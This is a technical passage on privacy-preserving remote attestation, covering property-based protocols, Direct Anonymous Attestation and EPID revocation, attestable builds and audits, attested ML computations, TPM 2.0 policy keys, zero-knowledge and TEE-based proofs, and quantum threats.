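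Certificates that expire make revocation lists unnecessary. In the 2006 protocol, the platform reveals the property number ps anyway, so the issuer could let it stand for "isolates programs, valid in June". In July the issuer would sign new certificates for every configuration except the withdrawn ones. All certificates must expire on the same date, because otherwise the date would help identify the configuration. A platform that downloads only its own certificate reveals its configuration to the download server, so it should fetch a large batch of certificates. For a million configurations, the issuer would publish about 620 MB a month.

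The group-signature design from 2004 withdraws a configuration by excluding its private key from the group. The simplest way is to create a new group and issue new keys to every member that still qualifies. Brickell and Li suggest this for chips once the revocation list passes a threshold, such as 2% of the group. Other schemes use an accumulator of the current members. The proof then takes the same time no matter how many members have left, but Brickell and Li note that every remaining member has to update its key whenever a member joins or leaves.

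The 2008 protocol needs no extra mechanism, because the two sides can simply leave the bad configuration off the next list.

| Method | Added to each attestation | When the withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation check, repaired | About 365 bytes per withdrawn configuration | When the verifier adopts the new revocation list |
| Expiring certificates | Nothing | When the old certificates expire |
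| New group | Nothing | When the verifier switches to the new group's key |
| New agreed list | Nothing | At the next attestation |

Expiring certificates suit large public systems best if verifiers can tolerate a bad configuration for a few weeks. For two organisations with a short list, changing the list is easier and faster.

All four methods expose platforms that are slow to update. If the only change since yesterday is the withdrawal of one configuration, a platform that passed yesterday and fails today almost certainly runs that one. The verifier then knows which bug to exploit. Withdrawing several configurations together weakens the inference but leaves the most urgent one in use longer. Owners can avoid the problem by installing the update before the next attestation.

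### Hiding which device is attesting

If a chip keeps using the same attestation key, verifiers can still recognise the platform and combine their results, so repeated questions reveal more. Fresh attestation keys would prevent this, but somebody has to certify that each one belongs to a genuine chip. An ordinary certification authority could do so, but it could always link the platform's transactions.

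Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) replaces that authority with an issuer that certifies each chip once. The original protocol uses the same kind of signature as the property certificates of 2006, with a secret key f in place of the configuration. In the simplified form that Brickell and Li describe, it works like this:

1. The chip picks a random secret f and sends the issuer R^f · S^v′ mod n, where the random number v′ hides f.
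2. The issuer, which knows which chip it is dealing with, returns the rest of a certificate (A, e, v) that satisfies Z = A^e · R^f · S^v mod n. It never learns f.
3. To sign a message, the platform disguises the certificate and proves in zero knowledge that it knows f and a valid certificate for it.
4. It also sends a base B and the value K = B^f mod p, where p is a public prime, and proves that this f is the one in the certificate.

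Step 4 determines whether anyone can link two signatures. If the platform picks a new random B each time, K changes too, and nobody without f can tell that two values of K came from the same chip. If B is derived from the verifier's name, K stays the same for that verifier. The verifier can then recognise a returning platform, but it cannot use K to match the platform to another verifier's records, because the other verifier sees a different K. Deriving B from the name lets a service count devices or notice one that signs suspiciously often, but privacy advocates disliked this option, according to Brickell and Li.

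DAA works with both property-based protocols without changing their proofs. The chip can use DAA to sign the commitment directly, or to sign the public half of a new attestation key, which then signs the commitment. The verifier learns that some genuine chip measured some acceptable configuration. With a random B, the verifier can no longer tell from the signatures that six answers came from one platform. A customer account or network address may still reveal this, so the platform needs a privacy policy even with DAA.

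The design is complex enough that mistakes can go unnoticed for years. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen used the automated tool ProVerif to find a privacy flaw in the original RSA-based protocol, which an attacker could exploit just by observing messages. They fixed the protocol and showed that the new version is secure in a symbolic model, which treats the cryptographic operations as perfect.

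The host must also trust the chip to keep the configuration secret, because the chip generates the random number r that hides it in both property-based protocols. A manufacturer that could predict r could compute C / h^r = g^cs and look up the configuration. The host cannot replace r, because the chip has already signed C.

### Detecting stolen keys

Someone who extracts a chip's secret f can sign a commitment to any configuration, so anonymity must not protect stolen secrets. DAA uses K to detect them. When a stolen f becomes public, for example in a program, it goes on a blacklist. For every signature, the verifier computes B^f′ for each f′ on the blacklist and rejects the signature if any result equals K. With B = 3 and K = 13 in the toy group, a blacklist containing 2 and 5 gives 9 and 13, so the verifier knows that the signer used the stolen secret 5. The platform does no extra work.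 Publishing f also makes all the chip's past signatures linkable, including those its owner made before the theft.

This method cannot detect a stolen key if the thief keeps it secret. If B comes from the verifier's name, a suspicious verifier can refuse the same K in future without knowing f, but other verifiers cannot use that K to recognize the key. If B is random, the verifier cannot do this either. The original scheme also gives the issuer no way to withdraw the certificate of a chip it later finds to be compromised.

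Brickell and Li, who worked at Intel, designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to fill these gaps. A verifier sends a suspicious signature to a revocation manager, which adds its pair (B, K) to a list. From then on, every chip has to prove that its own secret key f did not produce any pair on the list. Someone using the stolen key can't prove this, so revocation works even if nobody knows the key or which chip it came from. Both sides need about six exponentiations per entry, or 1,200 for a list of 200. To keep lists short, the issuer can divide chips into groups of, say, 10,000, but the verifier then learns which group a platform belongs to.

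DAA has become less common in products. The current TPM specification, version 2.0, supports faster forms of it based on elliptic curves, but Intel, which used EPID to attest its SGX enclaves, shut down its EPID attestation service in April 2025. Intel's current method uses ordinary signatures backed by a certificate for the individual processor, so a verifier that sees the certificate can recognise the machine.

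## How can anyone know that a certified configuration has the property?

The protocols prove that a platform's configuration is certified or listed, but not that whoever certified or listed it was right. Suppose a laboratory certifies that an operating system keeps programs isolated, but a bug lets one program read another's memory. Every platform running that system will pass attestation until somebody finds the bug and the laboratory withdraws its certificate.

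In 2004 Sadeghi and Stüble left the evaluation of properties out of scope. They thought even the content providers who would demand a property could not yet specify it formally. They suggested a procedure like the one in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Under this standard, users or vendors write a protection profile, which lists requirements for a type of product without assuming a particular design, and evaluators check products against it. For attestation, consumers could write a profile for privacy, and content providers could write one for copy protection. The certificate issuer would then evaluate configurations against each profile.

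Evaluating the software isn't always enough. Sadeghi and Stüble point out that a platform's properties also depend on its local security policy, even if its operating system has passed an evaluation at EAL7, the highest Common Criteria level. A system that can isolate programs may not do so if the administrator has given one of them access to everything. This was another reason they favoured a small security kernel, which leaves complicated policies to the applications.

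### Testing behaviour with a trusted virtual machine

In semantic remote attestation, a trusted virtual machine tests programs for the verifier. Haldar and colleagues tried this out by modifying a Java virtual machine and running two applications on it.

One was a simplified version of Gnutella, a file-sharing network whose computers accepted each other's messages without checking them. An attacker could flood a victim's machine with requests by announcing that it held a popular file. In the prototype, the verifier sent the virtual machine a small program that checked outgoing messages to ensure that the computer announced only its own address and that any file it offered existed. Exchanging 5,000 messages and replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with or without the checks.

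The other application was a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. The server sent machines tests of speed and floating-point accuracy, and could use the results to decide how much work to give each machine and how far to trust its answers.

The Gnutella check examines a program's behavior while it runs, which start-up measurements cannot do, and it works with any client program. But both applications tested narrow properties, and neither test would show that a platform isolates programs. Haldar and colleagues found few existing analyses that a remote party would want, because most were designed to protect a machine from incoming code. They suggested information-flow analysis, which can show whether a program leaks confidential data.

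The verifier has to trust the virtual machine, the software beneath it and the standard libraries. Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so their prototype's signatures relied on the operating system alone. The platform's owner also has to restrict which tests the verifier can run. If the verifier could run any code, it could have the virtual machine hash the application and report the result, which would be binary attestation again.

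### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee introduced proof-carrying code in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). A program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy published by the recipient. To check the proof, the recipient first works backwards through the machine code to derive a logical statement, called the verification condition, which is true only if every instruction is safe. For a program that receives an address, loads the second word stored there and returns it, the condition is that the second word is readable and contains an integer. If the policy guarantees that the address points to a pair of integers, a short proof is enough. If someone alters the program to load a third word, the recipient will derive a different condition, which the old proof does not prove.

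Necula estimated in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that a simple proof checker needs only a couple of pages of code. The recipient must trust this checker and the soundness of the policy, but not the compiler or any certifier. The method can also make programs faster, because they need no safety checks while running. Packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system, ran ten times faster with proofs than equivalent filters in the usual interpreted language.

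However, the proof covers only what the policy requires. Necula's main example is a function that adds up the numbers in a list, and the policy requires it to read only valid memory and return an integer. A function that always returned zero would also satisfy this policy. Necula also doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size unless compilers produced the proofs. Sadeghi and Stüble saw proof-carrying code as a long-term hope.

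The recipient derives the condition from the machine code, so it must have the code. A vendor that wants to keep its software secret therefore cannot use proof-carrying code directly to convince a remote verifier.

### Connecting the source code to the binary

Auditors usually examine source code, but attestation measures the binary. If the build is reproducible, anyone with the source can compile it to the same binary and compare its measurement with the attested one. In practice this rarely works. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of software for trusted execution environments (TEEs). Only 27 came with both source code and a reference measurement or binary, and the researchers could reproduce the measurement for ten of these, three only with information from the developers. Of the 12 developers they interviewed, ten said they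 didn't consider or prioritize reproducibility.

An attestable build links a binary to its source without requiring that rebuilds produce identical bits. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) runs the compiler inside a TEE, and its prototype can build large projects such as the Clang compiler without changes to the source or build scripts. As *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) explains, a small program in the TEE hashes the source before the build starts, runs the build in a sandbox, and hashes the result. The TEE then signs both hashes together with its own measurement. Build scripts can run arbitrary code, so the sandbox is needed to keep them from tampering with the program that records the hashes.

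The verifier still has to know the measurement of a genuine builder. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first builder reproducible but leave this for future work. Arko and Asad, whose company develops a similar system, say they have made theirs reproducible, so a verifier can rebuild it from public source. They also stress that an attested build is not evidence that the source is free of backdoors.

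### Auditing code without disclosing it

In October 2026 Imamura combined attestable builds with what he calls an attestable audit. The aim is to convince a verifier that secret software has a property, even if the verifier doesn't trust the developer. It works like this:

1. The developer gives the source code and build settings to a builder in a TEE. The builder hashes both, compiles the code and measures the binary, and the TEE signs a report of the results.
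2. The developer gives the same source and settings to an auditor program in a TEE. The auditor hashes them and runs tests such as static analysis, fuzzing or an AI code review. The TEE signs a second report, which includes the verdicts.
3. The developer installs the binary on the platform and sends both reports to the verifier.
4. The platform attests the measurement of the binary it is running, in the usual way.
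5. The verifier checks the signatures on the two reports and confirms that the builder and auditor match their public versions.
6. It then compares the values that the reports have in common.

| Value | Build report | Audit report | Platform's attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hash of the build settings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measurement of the binary | Yes | No | Yes |
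| Audit settings and verdicts | No | Yes | No |

If a developer has clean code audited but builds a version with a backdoor, the source hashes will differ. If the developer builds the clean code but installs another binary, the installed binary's measurement will not match that of the build. The builder and auditor must be open to inspection, but the audited software can stay secret and its build need not be reproducible. The auditor can also check a private formal proof, which gives the verifier the benefit of proof-carrying code without revealing the code.

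Imamura's design hides the contents of the software but gives the verifier the exact measurement of the running binary, so the verifier can recognise each version. The TPM protocols instead hide which of several known configurations a platform runs.

A hash also hides its input only if nobody can guess that input. If the build settings are twenty on/off options in a known format, a verifier can hash all of the roughly one million combinations and find the one that matches. Adding a long random string to the settings file would prevent this, and the two reports would still match.

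Imamura implemented only the part of the design that generates audit certificates, not the build or the verifier's comparisons. A Python program running in an Intel SGX enclave checks the syntax of a Python script and scans it with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. The enclave's signed report includes the verdicts and a hash of the script. The prototype shows that existing audit tools can run in a TEE, but it doesn't test the whole chain.

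### What an audit certificate leaves open

A developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Imamura proposes that verifiers specify which audits they require. That may not be enough for audits that involve chance, such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to see whether it fails. If one fuzzing run has a 90% chance of finding a particular bug, a developer who repeats it 22 times has about a 90% chance of getting at least one report that misses the bug.

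Publicly recording every run before it starts would expose such repetition. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, proposes a public ledger for claims about code, and Imamura notes that it could hold audit results. But preventing repetition would require the auditor not to start a run until the ledger had recorded it.

The verifier also has to trust the tools. A malicious compiler could insert a backdoor while compiling clean source code, and both reports would still be valid. Because the tools are public, anyone can check them for such tampering, but it's possible that nobody will. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) cites serious vulnerabilities in open-source software as evidence that transparency doesn't ensure security.

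Certificates can become invalid even if the software hasn't changed. When a manufacturer fixes a flaw in its TEE, it revokes the vulnerable version, and the developer must repeat every build and audit that ran on that version. Unless the build is reproducible, the new binary will probably have a different measurement, so the developer must install it on every platform. Software can also change while its certificate stays valid. If a program loads a shared library when it starts, an administrator can replace the library without changing the program's measurement, so the platform must measure the library separately.

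Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the TEE and remove the need to trust its hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) uses them to prove that a binary was compiled from particular source code. Imamura considers them impractical for whole builds, fuzzing or AI code reviews, because they require more resources as the computation becomes more complex.

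### Certifying models and computations

*PAL*M*, a framework that Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues published in January 2026, uses attestation to prove properties of large generative models and their data. It certifies that a particular computation took place, for example that a given model achieved a given score on a given test, whereas the TPM protocols certify properties of a platform. Evidence about the model is not evidence that the platform isolates programs, or vice versa.

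The prototype runs in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. Intel's TDX technology isolates the virtual machine from the operator of the host machine. Someone requests an operation, such as fine-tuning or evaluation, and sends a challenge. The virtual machine hashes the inputs, carries out the operation and hashes the outputs. It then puts the operation's name, the challenge and the hashes into a report that the processor's attestation system signs. The GPU's attestation is also included.

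For an evaluation, the evidence contains hashes of the model, its tokenizer (which converts text into numbers), the test data and the score. The model and data can stay secret. A verifier can also link reports by their hashes. If the model hash in a fine-tuning report reappears in a report about an answer, the fine-tuned model produced that answer.

Training data are often too large for protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the machine's operator controls. The operator could change a record after the virtual machine hashes the whole dataset but before it uses that record. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the hashes together modulo a large prime. Training usually reads records in random order, but the order doesn't affect the product.

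If the hashes are 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 23, the product modulo the prime is 13 in any order. If the operator replaces the record whose hash is 5 with one whose hash is 4, the product becomes 15. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, because otherwise the operator could swap two records without changing the product.

This takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, which matters little when a model takes hundreds of milliseconds per record but a lot in simple data processing. Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as below 11% for common operations, although their detailed results reach 11.4%. They also divide the added time by the total time, including the measurements, whereas the table compares the added time with the time the same task took in a confidential virtual machine without the measurements.

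| Operation | Without measurements | With measurements | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B (storing it at lower precision) | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5.1% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Evaluating Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU test | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
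| Preprocessing 1% of the BookCorpus dataset | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |
| Calculating statistics on all of BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Single-prompt test with Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |

The figures for training, fine-tuning, evaluation and data processing are for data on disk. When all of BookCorpus fitted in protected memory, hashing it took about three seconds and the increase in the statistics test was negligible. In the single-prompt test, most of the added time was spent on measurements, mainly of the 15 GB model. The chat session spent hardly any more time on measurements than the single prompt did, so the added time per prompt falls quickly if a server hashes the model once and keeps it in protected memory.

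Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated tool, to verify that an attacker who controls the host cannot forge or replay the evidence undetected. They treated the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit and excluded physical attacks from the threat model.

The verifier still needs a trusted authority to explain what the hashes refer to. A report can prove that a model scored 70% on the dataset with a certain hash, but the authority has to confirm that this dataset is the genuine test and that a score of 70% means the model is suitable. If the authority published an ordinary hash of the dataset, it won't match the product of the record hashes, so the framework can produce another report showing that both values came from the same data. Producing that report took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, but the verifier can reuse the result.

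This framework does not keep the platform's configuration private. The verifier receives exact measurements of the virtual machine and Intel's TDX software, along with the GPU's report of its firmware and driver.

### What the verifier has to believe

All these approaches rely on somebody having chosen the right property, test or policy. They differ in what else the verifier must trust besides the chip that attests the platform.

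| Approach | What the verifier has to believe |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by a certificate issuer | The issuer examined the right binary and settings, and judged them competently and honestly |
| Semantic remote attestation | The virtual machine and the software beneath it run the test correctly |
| Proof-carrying code | The proof checker is correct and the safety policy is sound |
| Attestable build and audit | The TEEs are secure, the tools are honest, and the audit would have found a violation |
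| *PAL*M* | The TEE and GPU are secure, the measured software is correct, and the authority identified the right data and models |

A property such as isolation must hold whatever programs the platform runs, so a formal proof is much stronger evidence for it than a test that found no failure. An attestable auditor could check such a proof for a small security kernel without revealing the kernel's code. Where no proof exists, the verifier must rely on an issuer's judgement. Attested audits can show that the issuer ran particular tests on the right software, but not that those tests were sufficient.

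## Can a configuration be hidden without changing the security chip?

The protocols of 2006 and 2008 both begin with the TPM committing to its own registers, with C = g^cs · h^r, and signing the result. TPMs have no command for this, a gap in the specification that Chen and colleagues noted in 2008. A firmware update would be enough to add one, but users cannot program a TPM's firmware, so the manufacturers would have to do it. They have little reason to do so unless the specification requires it.

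The TPM2_Commit command in TPM 2.0 performs the first half of a DAA signature. The host supplies a base B, the chip picks a random number k, and the command returns B^f and B^k, where f is the chip's secret key. The command does not use the register values, so it does not commit to the configuration. A TPM can use DAA to sign a quote, but this hides only which chip signed it, because the quote still contains a digest of the registers. No later revision of TPM 2.0 appears to have added a command that commits to the configuration.

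A platform with an ordinary TPM can still hide its configuration by changing what goes into the registers, restricting when the chip will use a key, or proving a statement about an ordinary quote.

### Recording a property in place of a hash

In 2007, Kühn, Selhorst and Stüble proposed changing the boot process rather than the chip. As Chen and colleagues describe the design, the TPM stores values that represent properties, such as the public key of a property certificate, instead of the usual file hashes, so an ordinary quote reports properties.

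Suppose a certificate issuer has certified that a thousand operating system kernels isolate programs. The boot loader hashes the kernel it is about to start and looks for a matching certificate. If the certificate is valid, the loader extends a register with the issuer's public key. The register therefore holds the same value whichever of the thousand kernels starts, and the verifier needs to recognise only that value.

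The loader must also record something, such as the kernel's hash, when it finds no valid certificate. Any software can extend a register, so if the loader recorded nothing, an uncertified kernel could add the issuer's key itself and produce the expected value. The kernel cannot remove a hash that the loader has already recorded.

The verifier must still recognise the exact boot loader, because the loader determines which properties are recorded. It must also recognise the firmware that measured the loader. If platforms use 40 firmware versions, 3 loaders and 1,000 kernels, the number of configurations to recognise falls from 120,000 to 120. The kernel is hidden, but the verifier learns the firmware and the loader, and the firmware usually identifies the machine's manufacturer.

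The design also helps with sealing, which *A practical property-based bootstrap architecture* (Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2009) addresses. Data sealed to the issuer's key stay readable under any kernel the issuer has certified.

Most PCs now do something similar. When UEFI Secure Boot is on, the firmware checks the boot loader's signature before starting it. It records in register 7 which signing keys it accepts and which of them verified the loader's signature. Updating the loader doesn't change the register if the signer stays the same. However, the verifier can rely on register 7 only if it trusts the firmware, whose exact measurement is in register 0. The signature also shows only who approved the loader, a much weaker property than isolation.

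Withdrawing a kernel is harder than in the 2006 protocol, because the loader checks the certificate before the platform has contacted the verifier. The loader needs a recent revocation list and should also record the list's version in the register. Otherwise, a platform could use an old list to keep starting a withdrawn kernel.

### Keys that work only in approved configurations

TPM 2.0 can attach a policy to a key so that the key works only if the policy is satisfied. *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) shows how a policy can depend on the boot measurements. The command TPM2_PolicyPCR adds the register values that record these measurements to the check, so the key works only if the device has started in a recognised state. An outside party can approve new states later by signing them. This is an ordinary use of the chip. In an Intel code sample, for example, an administrator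 signs the sets of register values that release a secret.

Debes, Giannetsos and Krontiris (2021), in *BLINDTRUST*, use the same commands for attestation. Their setting is a network of virtual machines and containers under the control of an orchestrator, the software that creates and manages them. The scheme works like this:

1. A new machine creates a signing key in its TPM. The key's policy allows its use only in states that the orchestrator has approved.
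2. The orchestrator checks that the machine created the key correctly, certifies it and gives the public half to the machine's neighbours.
3. The orchestrator signs a digest of the machine's acceptable configuration and sends it to the machine.
4. The machine measures its actual configuration into the TPM's registers.
5. A neighbour sends a random number. The TPM signs it only if the registers match what the orchestrator approved.

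The neighbour receives a signature on its random number, which reveals nothing about the software. It needs no reference values, and if no valid signature arrives, it treats the machine as untrusted. An earlier scheme, CloudVaults, tied each key to one exact set of register values, so every update meant creating a new key and distributing it to all the neighbours. In *BLINDTRUST*, the key's policy names only the orchestrator, so the same key keeps working after an update once the orchestrator has signed the new state.

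The orchestrator knows every machine's configuration, which is unobjectionable when it created the machines. Where the platform has a different owner, a certificate issuer could take the orchestrator's place without learning so much. The approvals need not mention a particular machine. The issuer could publish one for each acceptable configuration:

approval = Sign(issuer's private key; policy for cs, P)

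TPM 2.0 lets a signed policy carry a label, which can name the property P. The platform creates a key whose policy accepts any approval from this issuer for P. At each attestation, the host gives the chip the approval for its own configuration. The chip compares the approved values with its registers, checks the issuer's signature and then lets the key sign the verifier's random number. The key's policy is the same for every configuration, so the verifier cannot tell which approval the host used.

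This is close to having the chip itself check the property certificate, a design that Sadeghi and Stüble thought would need a new TPM. The key's policy also fixes the issuer from the start, so a host cannot invent one, as it could in that scheme. The verifier has to check once that a genuine TPM holds the key, that the key cannot leave the chip, and that no password can bypass the policy. The TPM can certify all of this with its attestation key.

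The evidence consists of a signature and the certificate for the key, so its size does not grow with the number of acceptable configurations. The chip does no unusual computation. As in 2006, the issuer has to sign a separate approval for every combination of register values, and platforms should download approvals in large batches.

A host can store an old approval and use it indefinitely, even after the issuer withdraws it, so Debes and colleagues require that at most one policy can unlock a machine's key at any time. An issuer could put an expiry date in the label, as with expiring certificates, and have platforms create a new key each month. The platform also remains recognisable by its key unless it changes keys and certifies them through DAA.

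Debes and colleagues implemented their protocol with a TPM and measured its performance, but left open whether a hardware chip protects the virtual TPMs in their model. Their scheme, like ordinary quotes, does not cover attacks that leave the measured files unchanged.

### Proving a statement about a signed report

General-purpose zero-knowledge proofs can work with a report exactly as the chip signs it. The platform keeps the report and proves that it holds one with a valid signature, the given random number, and a configuration on the list.

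Such a statement has a public part, x, which both sides know, and a private part, w, which only the prover knows. Here

x = (pk, Nv, L) and w = (M, σ, cs)

where pk is the chip's public key, Nv the verifier's random number, L the list of acceptable configurations, M the report, σ its signature and cs the platform's configuration. The pair (x, w) satisfies the relation if all four conditions hold:

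1. σ is a valid signature on M under pk.
2. M contains Nv.
3. M contains the hash of cs.
4. cs is on L.

To hide the chip as well, the prover moves pk and the manufacturer's certificate for it into the private part, and the public part contains only the manufacturer's key. To use a certificate issuer instead of a list, the prover replaces the fourth condition with a check of the issuer's signature on (cs, P). Any condition that a program can test would work, such as a firmware version of at least 5.

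The proof has to show that the prover knows a suitable w, not just that one exists, because every possible report has a valid signature, even if nobody without the key can find it. *Prezta* (2026) gives the usual definition of a SNARK, the most common kind of short general-purpose proof. Its "knowledge soundness" condition requires that an efficient algorithm could extract, from anyone who can produce convincing proofs, a w that satisfies the relation. The definition also requires the proof to be short compared with the statement and its private inputs.

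Zero knowledge is a separate condition, and *Prezta* doesn't need it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that people who work with cryptocurrencies often call proofs "ZK" when they are short but not zero-knowledge. A proof system that only compresses a computation may leak parts of the private input, so a platform owner has to check that the system also hides the configuration.

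*Trustless Attestation Verification With Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, by Lu and Sun, describes an open-source prototype from TikTok that checks TEE attestation reports inside a zero-knowledge proof. A cloud provider often checks reports for its customers, who must then trust the provider's checking service. The prototype lets the service prove to them that it ran the check correctly. A consortium would audit the check and generate two keys, one for making proofs and one for verifying them.

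The prototype is designed for correctness, and the service still sees the report. To keep the configuration private, the platform itself would have to make the proof. Lu and Sun also build the reference values into the equations that describe the check, so every update to the list of values would require new equations and new keys. For attestation, it would be better to supply the list as a public input.

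### How long such a proof takes

A general-purpose proof system first translates the check into a large set of simple equations. The number of equations largely determines how long a proof takes to make. Formats and signatures not designed for such proofs produce many equations, because some operations need one for every bit.

*Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an ordinary web certificate chain, which takes 3 million equations, and estimates that a proof would take one to two minutes with recent systems. That delay would be acceptable for a platform that attests once a day, but too long for a server that attests to every new customer.

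Specialised proofs are much faster. Frigo and shelat's *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) presents a proof system designed around ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature that many TPMs and TEEs use. It reports that proving knowledge of one signature takes 60 milliseconds, and that a complete proof about a digital driving licence, which involves two signatures and some hashing, takes 1.2 seconds on a phone. Hiding a quote and the certificate for the chip's key takes similar work, so if the signatures use ECDSA, the proof should take seconds at most on a PC.

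### Keeping the signature out of the proof

Much of the work goes into checking the signature, and a platform can avoid this if it doesn't need to hide its attestation key. As *TPM-Attest* (2026) describes, a quote signs a single composite digest of the selected registers, together with the verifier's random number. Withholding the register values does not hide them, because the verifier can hash every configuration on the list and compare the results with the digest. But the host can prevent this by adding a random value to one of the registers:

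1. The host resets register 23, which ordinary software on a PC may do, and extends it with a random number.
2. It requests a quote of registers 0 to 9, which describe the boot process, and register 23.
3. The chip signs Nv and the digest d = H(PCR₀ ‖ … ‖ PCR₉ ‖ PCR₂₃).
4. The host sends the quote and a zero-knowledge proof that it knows values that hash to d, with the first ten on the agreed list.

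The verifier checks the chip's signature in the usual way. It can't test candidate configurations against d because it doesn't know the value in register 23. The host can't pretend that d contains other register values, because it would need two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. So d is a commitment to the configuration, and an unmodified TPM has signed it. Unlike in the 2006 and 2008 protocols, the host picks the random number itself, so it doesn't have to trust the chip's.

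The fast proofs of 2006 and 2008 rely on equations between powers, so they don't apply to the commitment, which is a hash. A general-purpose proof has to reproduce the SHA-256 calculation. The eleven registers contain 352 bytes, which SHA-256 processes in six blocks. Each block takes about 30,000 equations, so the total is about 180,000. At the speed that Russinovich and colleagues assume for 3 million equations, the proof would take roughly four to seven seconds.

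Checking a short list adds little to the proof. For a million configurations, the proof could use a binary tree of hashes, in which twenty hashes connect an entry to a single published value. With SHA-256, those twenty hashes would add about 1.2 million equations and bring the time to between half a minute and a minute. But the tree can use any hash function, and some newer ones need about a hundredth as many equations.

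The rest of the quote stays visible, even if DAA hides the chip's key. It includes the TPM's firmware version and a count of how often the machine has restarted, which may help a verifier recognise the machine.

### Letting a measured program read the report

Instead of a mathematical proof, Russinovich and colleagues propose to use the attestation report of a TEE, which they call a confidential computing proof. The two sides agree on a program that checks the statement. The platform runs it in a TEE, and the program requests a report from the hardware only if the check succeeds. Applied to a hidden configuration, the steps are as follows:

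1. The platform starts a TEE whose initial memory contains the program, the list L and the verifier's random number.
2. The hardware measures this memory.
3. The platform gives the program its quote and register values.
4. The program tests the four conditions. If they all hold, it requests an attestation report, which the platform sends to the verifier.

The verifier checks that the report comes from trusted hardware, that the program's measurement matches the agreed program, and that the measured memory contains the right list and random number. The verifier learns nothing about the quote, because the hardware took the measurements before the program received the quote. To avoid starting a TEE for every request, a single program can keep running and include the list and random number in the message signed as part of each report.

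Imamura applies the same principle to software builds and audits. The program also does the same job as IBM's verification proxy, but the TEE is supposed to hide the measurements from its operator. The platform's owner therefore no longer has to trust the operator to keep them secret.

According to Russinovich and colleagues, the program runs with less than 10% overhead on recent TEEs, while making a zero-knowledge proof still takes several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself. This rules out such proofs for large computations, but checking one report is a very small computation. If the check takes a millisecond, a thousandfold slowdown would make it take one second.

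For the verifier, both kinds of proof are cheap. Russinovich and colleagues give these approximate figures:

| Proof | Size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Basic zero-knowledge proof | 64 bytes | Under 1 ms |
| Nova, a proof system for large computations | 9 KB | 100 ms |
| Compressed AMD SEV-SNP attestation report | 640 bytes | 13 ms |
| Compressed Intel SGX attestation report | 2,355 bytes | 27 ms |

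The choice between them therefore depends mostly on what the verifier is willing to trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier still trusts the TPM and must also trust the software that translates the check into equations. A mistake in the equations could let a bad configuration pass. Some systems also need a trusted set-up, and anyone who kept its secret values could forge proofs. This is why Lu and Sun suggest that a consortium generate the keys.

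With a confidential computing proof, the verifier also has to trust the TEE. Russinovich and colleagues point out that if a cosmic ray flips a bit during the check, a TEE may sign a false result, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would fail to verify. Deliberate attacks are a greater danger. An owner who extracts the TEE's attestation key, as in the TEE.fail attack, can sign a favourable verdict without running the program. But if the platform's original report comes from a TEE of the same type, the owner could have forged that report in the same way, so the second TEE adds less risk.

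Running the program at a neutral cloud provider makes physical attacks by the owner harder, but the owner then depends on the TEE to hide the measurements from the provider. Some information can still leak despite hardware isolation. For example, if the program stops searching the list when it finds a match, its running time could reveal the match's position, so it should always search the whole list.

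A TEE on the owner's premises avoids sending the measurements elsewhere, but its signature may identify the individual processor. Russinovich and colleagues note that verifiers may insist on knowing which processor signed so that they can check whether it has been revoked, and that they could then link its transactions. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the processor's identity, but few products support this.

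For a platform with a TPM 2.0, a key with a policy is the simplest of these methods if an issuer is willing to sign approvals. Without an issuer, a proof about a quote with a random register is better if the verifier doubts the TEE, and a confidential computing proof is better if speed matters more.

### What a quantum computer would break

A large quantum computer could factor RSA moduli and compute discrete logarithms. An attacker with one could work out a chip's private attestation key from the public key and use it to sign false reports. The attacker could also forge the 2006 property certificates and open a commitment as any configuration.

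These attacks matter only once such a computer exists. Each attestation answers a fresh random number, so a forgery made years later cannot pass a check today. But an attacker could still break privacy by recording evidence now and analysing it later.

The commitment and the ring signatures of 2008 would still hide the configuration, because they hide it even from someone with unlimited computing power. The 2006 proof would also hide it if the proof used the longer mask and the issuer's key was correctly formed.

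The 2006 revocation check is an exception, because the host also sends U = u^r. In the toy group (P = 23, g = 3, h = 2), suppose C = 4, u = 4 and r = 6, so U = 2. A quantum computer can recover r = 6 from U and divide C by 2⁶, which gives 13. Since 13 = 3⁵ mod 23, the platform had configuration 5. A platform that needs lasting privacy should therefore use a version without U.

DAA has a similar problem. A quantum computer could find the chip's secret f from B and K = B^f, and then link all the chip's recorded signatures, even those with a random B.

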